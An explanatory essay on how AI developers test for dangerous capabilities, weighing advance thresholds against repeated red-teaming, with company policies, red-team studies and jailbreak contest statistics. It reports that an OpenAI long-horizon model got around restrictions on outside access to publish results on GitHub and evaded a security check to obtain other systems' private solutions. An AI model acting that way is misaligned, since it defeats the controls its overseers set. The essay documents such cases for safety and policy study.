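# Detecting dangerous AI capabilities: thresholds agreed in advance or repeated red-teaming

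## Two ways of looking for a dangerous capability

Dangerous capability testing checks whether an AI model can do things that could cause or enable severe harm, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. Developers have to test because they cannot infer a model's abilities from its design. Training improves a model at many tasks at once, including some that nobody chose. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared the situation around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 to a car industry in which any new car might surprise its makers by having a rocket booster.

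Most people in the field agree that somebody should test AI models for dangerous capabilities, but they disagree about how to test and what should follow from the results. Some want developers to write down in advance the level of ability that would be too dangerous without extra protection, and then to check for it at fixed intervals. Others put more trust in attacking each model repeatedly, from every angle testers can think of, and in learning from how people use it after release. Most large developers do some of both, which makes the disagreement harder to follow.

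### The vocabulary, on a harmless example

The operator of a website where people play chess against each other might worry that players will cheat by asking a chatbot for moves. The chatbot is a frontier model if it is among the most capable general-purpose models of its day, so a program that plays superb chess and does nothing else is not one. In this example, strong chess represents a dangerous capability, which is something a model can do that could cause or enable the harm in question, whether or not it normally does it. For instance, a chatbot may be able to play very strong chess even if it declines every request for a move.

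A capability evaluation tests the ability itself, for example with two hundred chess positions whose best moves are known. The score depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. A model will probably play better if testers let it draw the board and check its reasoning than if they demand an instant answer. A safeguard is anything that keeps the ability from doing harm. Examples are training the model to refuse, filtering out chess moves, and securing the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model elsewhere.

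A capability threshold is a level of ability, written down before testing, at which stated safeguards must be in place. The website might decide to turn on the filter once the chatbot solves 70 percent of the positions. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to expose a model's harmful abilities or weak safeguards. A tester might pretend to be writing a novel about a grandmaster to get the chatbot to suggest moves.

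Real thresholds are rarely as simple as 70 percent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of ability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), and other companies watch similar ones. Most describe the dangerous level in words. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, surveyed twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In that survey, Anthropic's threshold for weapons of mass destruction was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use them. This wording is based on uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools they have. Two companies, xAI and Magic, rely more on scores in standard tests. Both kinds of threshold use the level of ability as a proxy for risk, as Pistillo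 points out in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025), and nobody measures the chance of a catastrophe directly.

Red-teaming varies just as much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, describes red-teaming as the dominant way of evaluating AI safety, but its rigor differs widely between exercises. Some red teams look for a fault they can already describe, while open-ended red-teaming aims to find kinds of danger that nobody has yet listed.

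*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large open-ended exercise. The researchers recruited 324 American crowdworkers and told them to make an AI assistant behave badly, with a short list of example topics and few other instructions. At each turn the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately let the workers decide what counted as "harmful". The exercise produced 38,961 attacks, and the replies ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical advice. But what the exercise could find depended on who took part. About 50 people made roughly 80 percent of the attacks, and the researchers did not know what expertise any of them had, so the exercise was poorly suited to finding, say, advanced knowledge of virology.

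### Can it, does it, and do the safeguards hold?

A test can show whether a model can do something harmful, whether it tends to, or whether its safeguards stop someone determined to make it do so. People often treat the answer to one of these questions as the answer to another. The chess chatbot, for example, might play brilliantly but never suggest a move unprompted, and have a filter that any patient cheat could get around.

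Testers have to remove a model's safeguards to measure its ability. Anthropic (2023) included this principle in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public commitment on catastrophic risk. A model needed the next level of protection if it showed the listed abilities, either as it was or after extra training that cost less than 1 percent of the original training run. Anthropic reasoned that a thief could almost certainly remove a model's training to refuse for that price. Testers who evaluate only the commercial version might therefore record a refusal even though the model has the dangerous knowledge.

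Testers leave safeguards on when checking whether they work. For models at that next level, Anthropic also promised to have world-class experts attack the product under realistic conditions, for at least many dozens of hours on each topic. It would release the model only if the experts failed to get help from it that significantly enabled catastrophic misuse. The two procedures could produce opposite results for the same model, and both results could be correct.

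A model's tendencies, which researchers usually call propensities, matter most when the worry is that it will do harm without being asked. Under its policy on severe risks, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind considers propensities when it assesses models that could automate AI research. For misuse by people, it looks instead at how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model and what other public models already offer.

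In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues compared models of three sizes and four types. They found that models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. At every size, the hardest to attack was a system that generated sixteen replies and showed the attacker only the two least harmful, though it tended to stay harmless by being evasive. These results are evidence about how well the safeguards worked and provide no evidence that the larger models were less able to do harm.

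### When the level is written and when the test is run

People who debate thresholds and red-teaming conflate two choices that a developer can make separately. The first is whether to write down the level of ability that counts as dangerous before or after anyone has seen the results. The second is whether to run the test on a schedule or in response to something such as a release, an incident or a suspicion.

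Some developers schedule tests by a model's progress as well as by the calendar. Anthropic's first policy set two triggers, the passing of three months and a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power that developers would have needed to train an equally able model without improving their methods. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold, according to METR. Microsoft makes a first check at least every six months.

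The two choices give four combinations.

| | Test on a schedule | Test in response to something |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous level written down before the results** | Anthropic's 2023 policy: tests for the next safety level every three months and at every fourfold rise in effective compute | The same policy: if a model already on sale proves able to pass those tests, Anthropic stops supplying it to new customers and reviews existing uses |
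| **Dangerous level judged after the results** | California's Senate Bill 53: large developers send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models (METR reproduces the text) | An invented case: after a run of suspicious wins, the chess website tests the chatbot and only then debates whether its score is alarming |

The Californian example fits its cell only if we consider the reporting clause alone, because the same law also requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their thresholds. The bottom-right cell is what people in this debate call after-the-fact testing. The top row is based on an if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model reaches capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, or we delay".

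Red-teaming fits all four cells, so it doesn't have its own. It is a way of testing that a developer can schedule every quarter or use after an incident. The developer can also decide beforehand which red-team result would count as a failure, as Anthropic did for its expert attacks. Red-teamers' findings can also inform a threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to give early warning, and these may draw on expert judgment as well as test scores.

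The two camps disagree about which method decides what happens next. In the 2022 exercise, the attacks decided it. The researchers used the workers' choices between replies to train a second model that scored harmfulness, then used those scores to build safer assistants. The procedure offered a way to improve a model, but it did not define any result that would require withholding one.

OpenAI's August 2026 announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, describes how tests and expert assessments over a few days led the company to conclude that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI already had a written definition of that level. One way for a model to meet it is to find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's rules also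 required safeguards at the Critical level during development, whatever the plans for release, so the company tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. Without the written definition, OpenAI would have had to discuss how worried to be about the same results.

### From red-teaming papers to the first laws

Red-teaming came before thresholds agreed in advance. In the same year as the crowdworker study, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) described how one language model could write attacks on another. A classifier trained to detect offensive content then found tens of thousands of offensive replies from a large chatbot. Neither paper set a level of harm at which a developer should withhold a model.

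METR, then called ARC Evals, developed that idea in 2023. Anthropic drew on its advice and put the first such policy into effect on 19 September. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described the general scheme, in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle with its current protections, and when it would stop deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. METR presented this as a first step that companies could take themselves, and expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough. OpenAI (2023) published a test version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

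The same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Only three already had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies joined later, and seventeen Chinese developers made similar commitments.

Such a policy is now usually called a frontier safety framework. The number of companies with such a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts. Of the twelve frameworks that METR examined in December 2025, nine contained capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with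 limited justification. Companies also revise their thresholds. The changelog reproduced in *Silent Revision* (2026) shows that Anthropic changed risk tiers or thresholds in a separate compliance framework in March, June and July 2026. Lawmakers have built on the company documents, especially in California and the European Union, and OpenAI (2026) has published a framework written to match both sets of rules.

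### Three positions

Supporters of thresholds agreed in advance want to settle the dangerous level, the date of the next check and the response before the results come in, when no product launch depends on them. Supporters of repeated red-teaming doubt that anyone can list the dangers of systems that do not exist yet. They would rather keep probing, and they favor iterative deployment, in which developers release models in stages and correct them using what they learn from real use. OpenAI credited its experience with iterative deployment in the opening lines of its 2023 framework, so both outlooks can appear in one document. A third group wants developers to report regularly on the risk from all their models, without a binding promise to stop if they get a particular result. Anthropic moved toward this position when it rewrote its policy in 2026, and METR has reviewed part of the Risk Report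 the company issued in February of that year.

Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can inform. Testers may miss abilities that a model has. A model, or the tools around it, may improve a great deal between checks. Tests may also be unable to show whether a model is above or below a threshold. Several developers faced a version of this problem in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Finally, a company may rewrite or drop a commitment once keeping it would prevent a release.

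## The case for thresholds and checks agreed in advance

Supporters of thresholds want developers to decide how they would treat a dangerous model before they have one. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on early proposals of this kind in 2023 and then encouraged companies to adopt them, explained the approach in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. He bases it on if-then commitments and calls a capability threshold a "tripwire". For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that customers can't easily get such help from it.

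A promise can have this form and still come too late, so supporters of thresholds want triggers that a test can set off. A government might promise to regulate AI models once somebody has done substantial harm with a biological weapon that they could not have made without a model's help. Or it might promise to act once volunteers in a controlled test complete difficult laboratory work with a model's help while a comparison group without the model fails. Similarly, for models that might copy themselves and keep running without permission, the trigger could be the first escape that causes serious harm, or a test in which a model shows many of the skills it would need to escape.

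### From a threat to a delay

The procedure has seven steps, starting with a threat model, which describes who might use an AI model to do harm, how they would do it and what stops them now. Karnofsky's example in the Carnegie Endowment primer is chemical and biological weapons. Somebody with the right experience could make some of these on a modest budget, without especially rare materials, but few people have the experience and fewer still would want to use it that way. Anyone with access to a model that could replace an expert adviser would no longer need that experience. Karnofsky adds that society might prevent such attacks in other ways, for instance by restricting DNA synthesis so tightly that even expert advice would not be enough.

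The developer then turns the threat into a capability threshold. Karnofsky's threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He assumes the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise in the subject.

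A follow-up paper, Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), gives criteria for choosing thresholds. The threat should be plausible, the ability should be one that might emerge fairly soon, and the description should be specific enough to guide test designers. The possible damage should be very high, by which Karnofsky means a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards should also be hard to provide, because if cheap precautions were enough, developers could take them as soon as the risk looked plausible. Of Karnofsky's six candidates, two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and the others are much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research.

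The most direct test would give novices a model and basic equipment, tell them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group that had only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can responsibly run that experiment, so testers use proxies. They can give volunteers comparable laboratory work with a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat, see where novices most need help, and later ask a real model the same questions. When Karnofsky wrote the primer, the most common method was simply to ask models questions about biology and chemistry. Answering those is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon, so a model that can't answer them is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but one that answers them all may still be a poor one.

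Karnofsky proposes "limit evals" for use once models pass the easy tests. These are the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run and use within a year or so. In one example, the model has to guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to cause a real catastrophe, but testers would have no practical way left to show this. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

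The fourth and fifth steps are to choose the test result that will raise the alarm and to decide how often to test. The alarm should go off below the dangerous level, and the gap between the two is the safety buffer. How large the buffer must be depends on the testing schedule. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a test at every fourfold rise in effective compute and set the buffer at a sixfold rise. If a model falls just short of the alarm at one test, its effective compute will have risen fourfold by the next, and would have to rise a further 1.5-fold for the model to become dangerous. That leaves some room for training to continue while testers finish their work. If Anthropic had tested only at every eightfold rise, the same model could have become dangerous before the next test. The policy also required quarterly tests, because better tools and extra training can improve a model without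 a new large training run. The arithmetic assumes that dangerous abilities grow in step with effective compute, so it isn't enough on its own to establish that a buffer is large enough.

The sixth step is to specify the safeguards. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, a determined customer must reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and a terrorist group must be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights. A developer can test the first safeguard by having a red team try to defeat it. A developer that publishes its weights can't maintain either one, since anyone can then obtain the weights and train the model to stop refusing. For such models, the commitment might amount to a ban on release, though Karnofsky leaves open whether the benefits of publishing would sometimes outweigh the risk.

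If the safeguards are missing, the last step is to hold off on releasing or even storing the model, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. Karnofsky would allow early, voluntary commitments to include an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a competitor that has made no such promise is close to building more capable models. He doesn't expect voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and wants regulation and outside auditors to take over.

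### The current thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In 2026, both companies published new versions of these rules that cover Karnofsky's example. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three risk tiers for such weapons, and the second applies when a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches Google DeepMind's critical level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and this adds to the expected harm on a severe scale.

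The companies measure this help against a world without today's chatbots. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline that excludes generative AI. The choice of baseline matters a lot because if developers compared each model only with the best one already on sale, a long series of small improvements might never count as uplift.

| | OpenAI, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
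|---|---|---|
| **What raises the alarm** | Scores on proxy tests, at levels that OpenAI sets beforehand | An "alert threshold", which flags that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment |
| **When the company tests** | Before release, and sometimes during development or after release | Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and again if a later version improves enough to undermine the earlier conclusion |
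| **How it allows for error** | It treats a single round of testing as showing the least a model can do | It may test more often, or adjust the alert threshold, if fast progress makes the buffer too small |
| **What it requires at the threshold** | Safeguards in proportion to the model's abilities and the way OpenAI plans to release it | Weights secured against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states, plus a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) |
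| **What happens if safeguards fall short** | No release until further measures reduce the risk enough | No outside release until the responsible people in the company judge the remaining risk acceptable |

Both companies tie testing mainly to releases, whereas Anthropic's 2023 schedule tied it to the calendar and the growth of the model. At OpenAI, a high score leads to further evidence, such as red-teaming by human experts and more expensive outside tests, and then to a judgment based on all the available evidence.

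OpenAI may soon rely less on thresholds to decide when extra scrutiny begins. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company is preparing a framework to implement this. Under such a rule, some of the scrutiny that a threshold would otherwise trigger would apply to every such run, whatever the tests had found.

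### Drawing the line before the result is known

The people who decide whether a new model is too dangerous usually work for the company that has just paid to build it. If they define "too dangerous" after seeing the results, they can choose a definition that lets the launch go ahead. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, makes the milder argument that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc and developers may find it harder to weigh benefits against risks. Outsiders can also hold a company to a written standard.

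This works only if the wording is precise enough that people who want to release a model can't interpret it in their own favor. It was not that precise in 2024, when Karnofsky objected that phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" left plenty of room for interpretation, and that companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. He didn't blame them for publishing early, since thorough research might have taken years. But OpenAI's 2026 wording still depends on what counts as "meaningful", and Google DeepMind's on what counts as "severe". The safeguards can be just as hard to define precisely. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, approves of the general direction of the measures against misuse but says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

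Google DeepMind also allows itself to update an alert threshold after a model sets off an alert, provided that it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. This can be sensible, because an alert that goes off for harmless models is not much use. But the company makes the decision after seeing the result, which advance thresholds are supposed to avoid.

If a company publishes a threshold in advance, it can still change it later, but outsiders can compare the two versions and ask for reasons. They couldn't do this with a standard that was only discussed in a meeting. Limit evals would help because a company would find it harder to reinterpret a described task than an adjective. Whether companies keep to their thresholds under commercial pressure is a separate question, more about their conduct than about how the thresholds are designed.

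### Agreement between people with different forecasts

Karnofsky also recommends if-then commitments as a compromise. People who expect a dangerous ability soon can support one because they think it will soon bring in strong safeguards. People who expect the ability much later, or never, can support the same commitment because they think it will require little more than some testing. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, he suggests that the dispute over publishing model weights could benefit in a similar way if the participants discussed which abilities would make publication too risky, rather than whether open models are good or bad.

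Sixteen companies committed in Seoul to setting thresholds, which is some evidence that this can work, although they did not agree on where to put them. The compromise will last only if people who doubt the danger trust the tests to raise few false alarms, and people who fear it trust the tests when they find nothing dangerous. The safety buffer makes this harder because it deliberately requires developers to pay for safeguards before their models are dangerous. A wider buffer therefore reassures people who fear the danger but is harder for those who doubt it to accept.

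Karnofsky concedes that some people at either end of the debate over AI risk will reject thresholds agreed in advance. Those who think the risks are huge and imminent may not find any version cautious enough, because testers will probably never be able to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous ability or will gain one from later improvements. Others doubt that weighing a technology's costs and benefits in advance is ever useful.

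A threshold is also easier to agree on when nobody expects a model to meet it that year. When Karnofsky wrote in 2024, even the best models seemed far from every proposed threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. By then, keeping the commitment was a much greater burden for OpenAI than paying for the tests.

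### Time to build the safeguards

Some safeguards take a long time to develop. In 2024 nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse harmful requests without also making it refuse nearly everything else, and protecting weights from a capable thief requires many separate measures, any one of which can fail. A company that has specified a dangerous ability in advance can estimate when its models will reach it and plan whom to hire and what to build by then. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, Anthropic reported that it had greatly increased hiring for its security, red-teaming and other teams to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next safety level.

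OpenAI's experience with Astra supports the claim that safeguards take time, but it is less encouraging about planning for them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the first warning about Astra, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A significant number of other research jobs also had to wait until engineers could move them to more secure environments, and the new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covered. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company released the model on 3 September with much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

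OpenAI had been using a "critical" level since 2023, but having one in writing didn't ensure that the safeguards would be ready. The threshold also wasn't the only reason for the slowdown, because OpenAI was responding to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Planning seems to have gone better with biology. OpenAI says it set out its plans for stronger safeguards in June 2025, while its models were still approaching the High threshold in that area.

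The lead-time argument assumes that developers can predict which safeguards they will need. Google DeepMind says it can't always do so for models beyond the current frontier, and may choose specific measures only when a model reaches the relevant capability level. Karnofsky answers that many threats call for the same protections, especially secure weights, so early work on these will probably be useful even if developers predict the wrong danger. This argument is more convincing for security than for filters, which engineers have to design around particular subjects.

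Some researchers want the warnings to start earlier, when a model gains skills it must have before it can do the dangerous thing. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) calls these skills precursory capabilities. A chatbot that loses track of the pieces can't play strong chess, for example, so the chess website might start building its filter when the chatbot learns to follow the board. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, would arrange such skills on a scale from the most basic to those closest to catastrophe. Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about each skill as soon as they found it, before releasing the model, and the institutes would alert each other. Companies could also add a safeguard at each point on the scale, so that protection increased in small steps.

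Google DeepMind adopted something similar in April 2026 when it added "tracked capability levels" below its critical ones. One covers models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out that they will significantly undermine human control. The company periodically assesses the risks of models at that level. The tracked level for biological and similar weapons, by contrast, marks a smaller harm rather than an earlier skill.

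Precursors give useful warning only if abilities appear in roughly the expected order and some time apart. A model might gain several in one training run, or develop the dangerous ability in a way nobody had predicted. Many precursors are also ordinary, useful skills, so a long list of them could produce frequent alarms about models that pose little danger.

### When the first incident is too late

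Society handles many new dangers by fixing problems after they occur, and Karnofsky accepts this approach for fraud. If criminals started using AI models to cheat people on a large scale, the first cases would lead banks to invest in better detection, which could greatly reduce the threat before the losses became too large. He reserves thresholds for abilities that could do enormous damage even after people had started to respond. A pandemic is the obvious example, because if somebody used a model to start one, correcting the model afterwards would not stop the disease. One estimate that he cites in the Carnegie Endowment primer put the economic output lost to Covid-19 by 2024 at $13.8 trillion.

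Triggers that take effect only after harm occurs are probably easier to get through a legislature, since nobody has to pay until the danger is beyond dispute. Triggers meant to take effect earlier require developers or governments to fund tests for harms that have never happened. Whether the tests are worth funding depends on how likely the harm is, how much earlier a test would reveal it, and how often the test would be wrong. For a potential pandemic, even a fairly small probability could justify a large testing budget.

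The argument is weaker where people can adapt. Google DeepMind recommends the same security level for models that reach its critical level in cyberattacks as for those that reach it in biology, even though well-resourced states might want to steal them. It reasons that automated defenses and social adaptation could limit the damage from a theft, so the benefit of higher security would not justify the harm to innovation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address many manipulation risks better than testing before release. Similarly, Karnofsky thinks people may best handle harms that build up through many small incidents by noticing and reacting to them. He also accepts that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of yet, and no developer can write a specific threshold for those.

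## The case for repeated red-teaming and learning from use

OpenAI first gave outside developers access to a large language model, GPT-3, in June 2020. Two years later, it reported that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most", and that it could not have gained such insights without real-world deployment. Supporters of repeated red-teaming expect misuse to keep differing from what developers feared most. If the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of, developers need a way to look for danger that doesn't start from a list of known risks.

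Repeated red-teaming and learning from use are compatible with thresholds. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) argues for iterative deployment and also keeps the company's Preparedness Framework, with its criteria for release. OpenAI says it once expected artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. A developer that expects a jump can only practice for it by treating current systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, so it can learn from each one how to make the next one safe while the public has time to adapt. This argument depends on gradual progress, because experience with the previous model would be a poor guide if a model gained a dangerous ability in one large step.

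Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the document subtly tipped the company toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI states no such rule, and writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize. But Brundage's objection points to a real gap, because a general commitment to learn from use, unlike a written threshold, can't settle who has to prove what before a release.

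### Harms without a test

Microsoft's AI red team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this work from benchmarking, in which a model's answers to a fixed set of test questions are scored. A benchmark measures harms that have already been defined. When a model gains a new ability, there may be no benchmark for the harm it could do, so the red team has to explore the harm first and work out how to measure it.

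In one operation, the team wondered whether newer models might be persuasive enough to defraud people. It connected a model to ordinary speech software, and the combined system could hold a spoken conversation aimed at scamming the listener. This was a proof of concept, and the team did not report how many people it would fool.

The language model couldn't speak to anyone by itself, so what it could do depended on the tools around it. Many of those tools, and many of the people who will combine them, appear only after a developer finishes testing. The surrounding software can also be vulnerable. In a video-processing product, Microsoft's team found an outdated component that could let an attacker reach internal systems, a flaw that testing the model alone would not have revealed.

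The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, take this argument further. A phishing email might tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to open a link. The email is ordinary, and the danger is in the linked page, which the model isn't shown. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think red teams shouldn't try to settle whether a model can be misused, since any model can be. They want red teams to find out what attackers have newly become able to do, such as automating every step of a cyberattack, from researching the victim to hiding the traces, so that defenders can prepare. Karnofsky's tripwires would also give early warning, but the developer would respond by adding safeguards or delaying, while Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly strengthen defenses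 outside the model.

A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects their blanket conclusion, since some safety measures work best inside the model and others in the product or its surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow exceptions, including that a model should always refuse to make sexual images of children. They also limit their argument mainly to misuse by people, so it is less useful for a model that causes harm without being asked.

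Even a well-chosen set of tests becomes less informative over time. Researchers call a test saturated when the models they want to compare all score so close to the limit that the results no longer separate them. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that models completed 9 percent of a set of apprentice-level hacking tasks from the UK AI Security Institute in late 2023 and 50 percent two years later. All three authors work for Scale AI, which sells red-teaming. Tests of safeguards can saturate too. In September 2026, Scale AI gave six models 1,849 written requests for help with cyberattacks, and the two best gave harmful, usable help on fewer than 1 percent. The same requests can reveal little more about those two models, although a new set might.

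Real use also provides far more trials than any laboratory. A popular chatbot almost certainly handles more conversations in a day than the largest red-teaming contests have collected in two years, so failures too rare to appear in testing can still appear in use. But few users are trying to cause a catastrophe, and those who are will probably hide it, so the first clear evidence of a dangerous ability might be the harm itself. Supporters of iterative deployment try to reduce this risk by starting with few users and monitoring use closely.

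### One full cycle

A cycle of red-teaming starts with choosing the testers. Microsoft often needs specialists because language models, which can reliably spot hate speech in another model's answers, are worse at judging answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. The company also recruits universities, researchers and regional experts through an External Red Team Alliance, as Siva Kumar describes in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (2026).

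Narayanan and Kapoor would put outsiders in charge of red-teaming. If a developer built the most powerful hacking system it could around its own model, and the system worked, the developer might be unable to stop others from doing the same. It would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway, so it would be better off not finding out. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a partial remedy, in which four research organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) examine the company's models and monitoring on site. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, though the assessors still depend on OpenAI for access.

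Microsoft's testers begin with a harm that might occur and work backwards to the ways somebody could bring it about. They play ordinary users, including people in distress, as well as attackers, because a model can do harm when nobody intends it. They use automated tools to repeat each attempt many times, because a model's answer to the same request may vary. The testers then have to sort their findings. After a single harmful answer, they may not know how often the model would repeat it, why it happened or how the model would answer similar requests.

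OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods. After the model had gone through OpenAI's existing tests, the company allowed limited, monitored use by its own staff. In one task, the model was told to post its results only to an internal messaging service. Earlier models had given up when they met the restrictions on outside access, but this one spent an hour finding a way around them and then published its results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. In another case, it evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem.

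OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can interrupt the work. It then recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The company restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

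This is good evidence that use can reveal failures that tests missed. It is weaker evidence that the fixes will keep working, because the retest was small, OpenAI graded it, and the situations resembled those the company had just worked on. The failures also mostly concerned what the model tended to do. Staff use might never reveal whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, since no employee would have reason to ask.

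The mistakes surfaced before any public release, so the episode supports releasing in careful stages more than releasing early. OpenAI still couldn't fully undo them. Other people had seen the results on GitHub before the company withdrew them, and six later record-setting entries in the same programming contest cited the results. The results were harmless, but a developer would have the same difficulty if a model published something dangerous.

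OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: contained research, monitored internal use and external release. It includes procedures for responding to incidents and disclosing them. A developer can also restrict a model to trusted users for a time, or use a threshold to govern the move from one stage to the next, as OpenAI did with Astra. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot return the model to an earlier stage.

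After release, a developer can pay outsiders who report new weaknesses, which software companies call a bug bounty. It can also monitor use. By 2024, OpenAI was using separate models to detect abuse, and had disclosed jointly with Microsoft that state-backed groups had misused its technology. Narayanan and Kapoor think detecting misuse this way is much easier than building safety into a model, because an analyst can examine hundreds of requests from one account, while the model has to screen each request as it arrives. When they wrote, though, developers had published too little for anyone to know how well monitoring worked. Drug regulators similarly combine trials before approval with monitoring afterwards.

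### Millions of attempts

Red-teaming has become much larger in scale since the 2022 crowdworker study, which collected 38,961 attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public contests in which people compete to break models' safeguards. By early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and more than $1 million in prizes. It also had reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks. The company keeps the benchmark questions private so that developers can't train on them.

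In a contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people tried to break 26 models, sending them 5.7 million messages. They succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8 percent of attempts, and about a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.3 percent against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Those differences help anyone choosing between models or checking whether a repair worked. But even 0.3 percent means one success in roughly 330 messages, which a determined attacker could easily send. The rates also depend on how skilled the participants were and what they tried to make the models do. Microsoft's team doesn't expect to reach zero, and compares its work to ordinary computer security, where defenders try to make an attack cost more than it is worth. A modest increase in cost may be enough to deter a fraudster, but a group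 that wanted to cause mass deaths might accept almost any expense.

### When capable models are everywhere

One developer's safeguards matter less if the attackers they stop can switch to another developer's model. In Scale AI's September test, a model whose weights anyone can download gave harmful, usable help on 44 percent of the requests, while every closed model from a leading developer did so on less than 16 percent.

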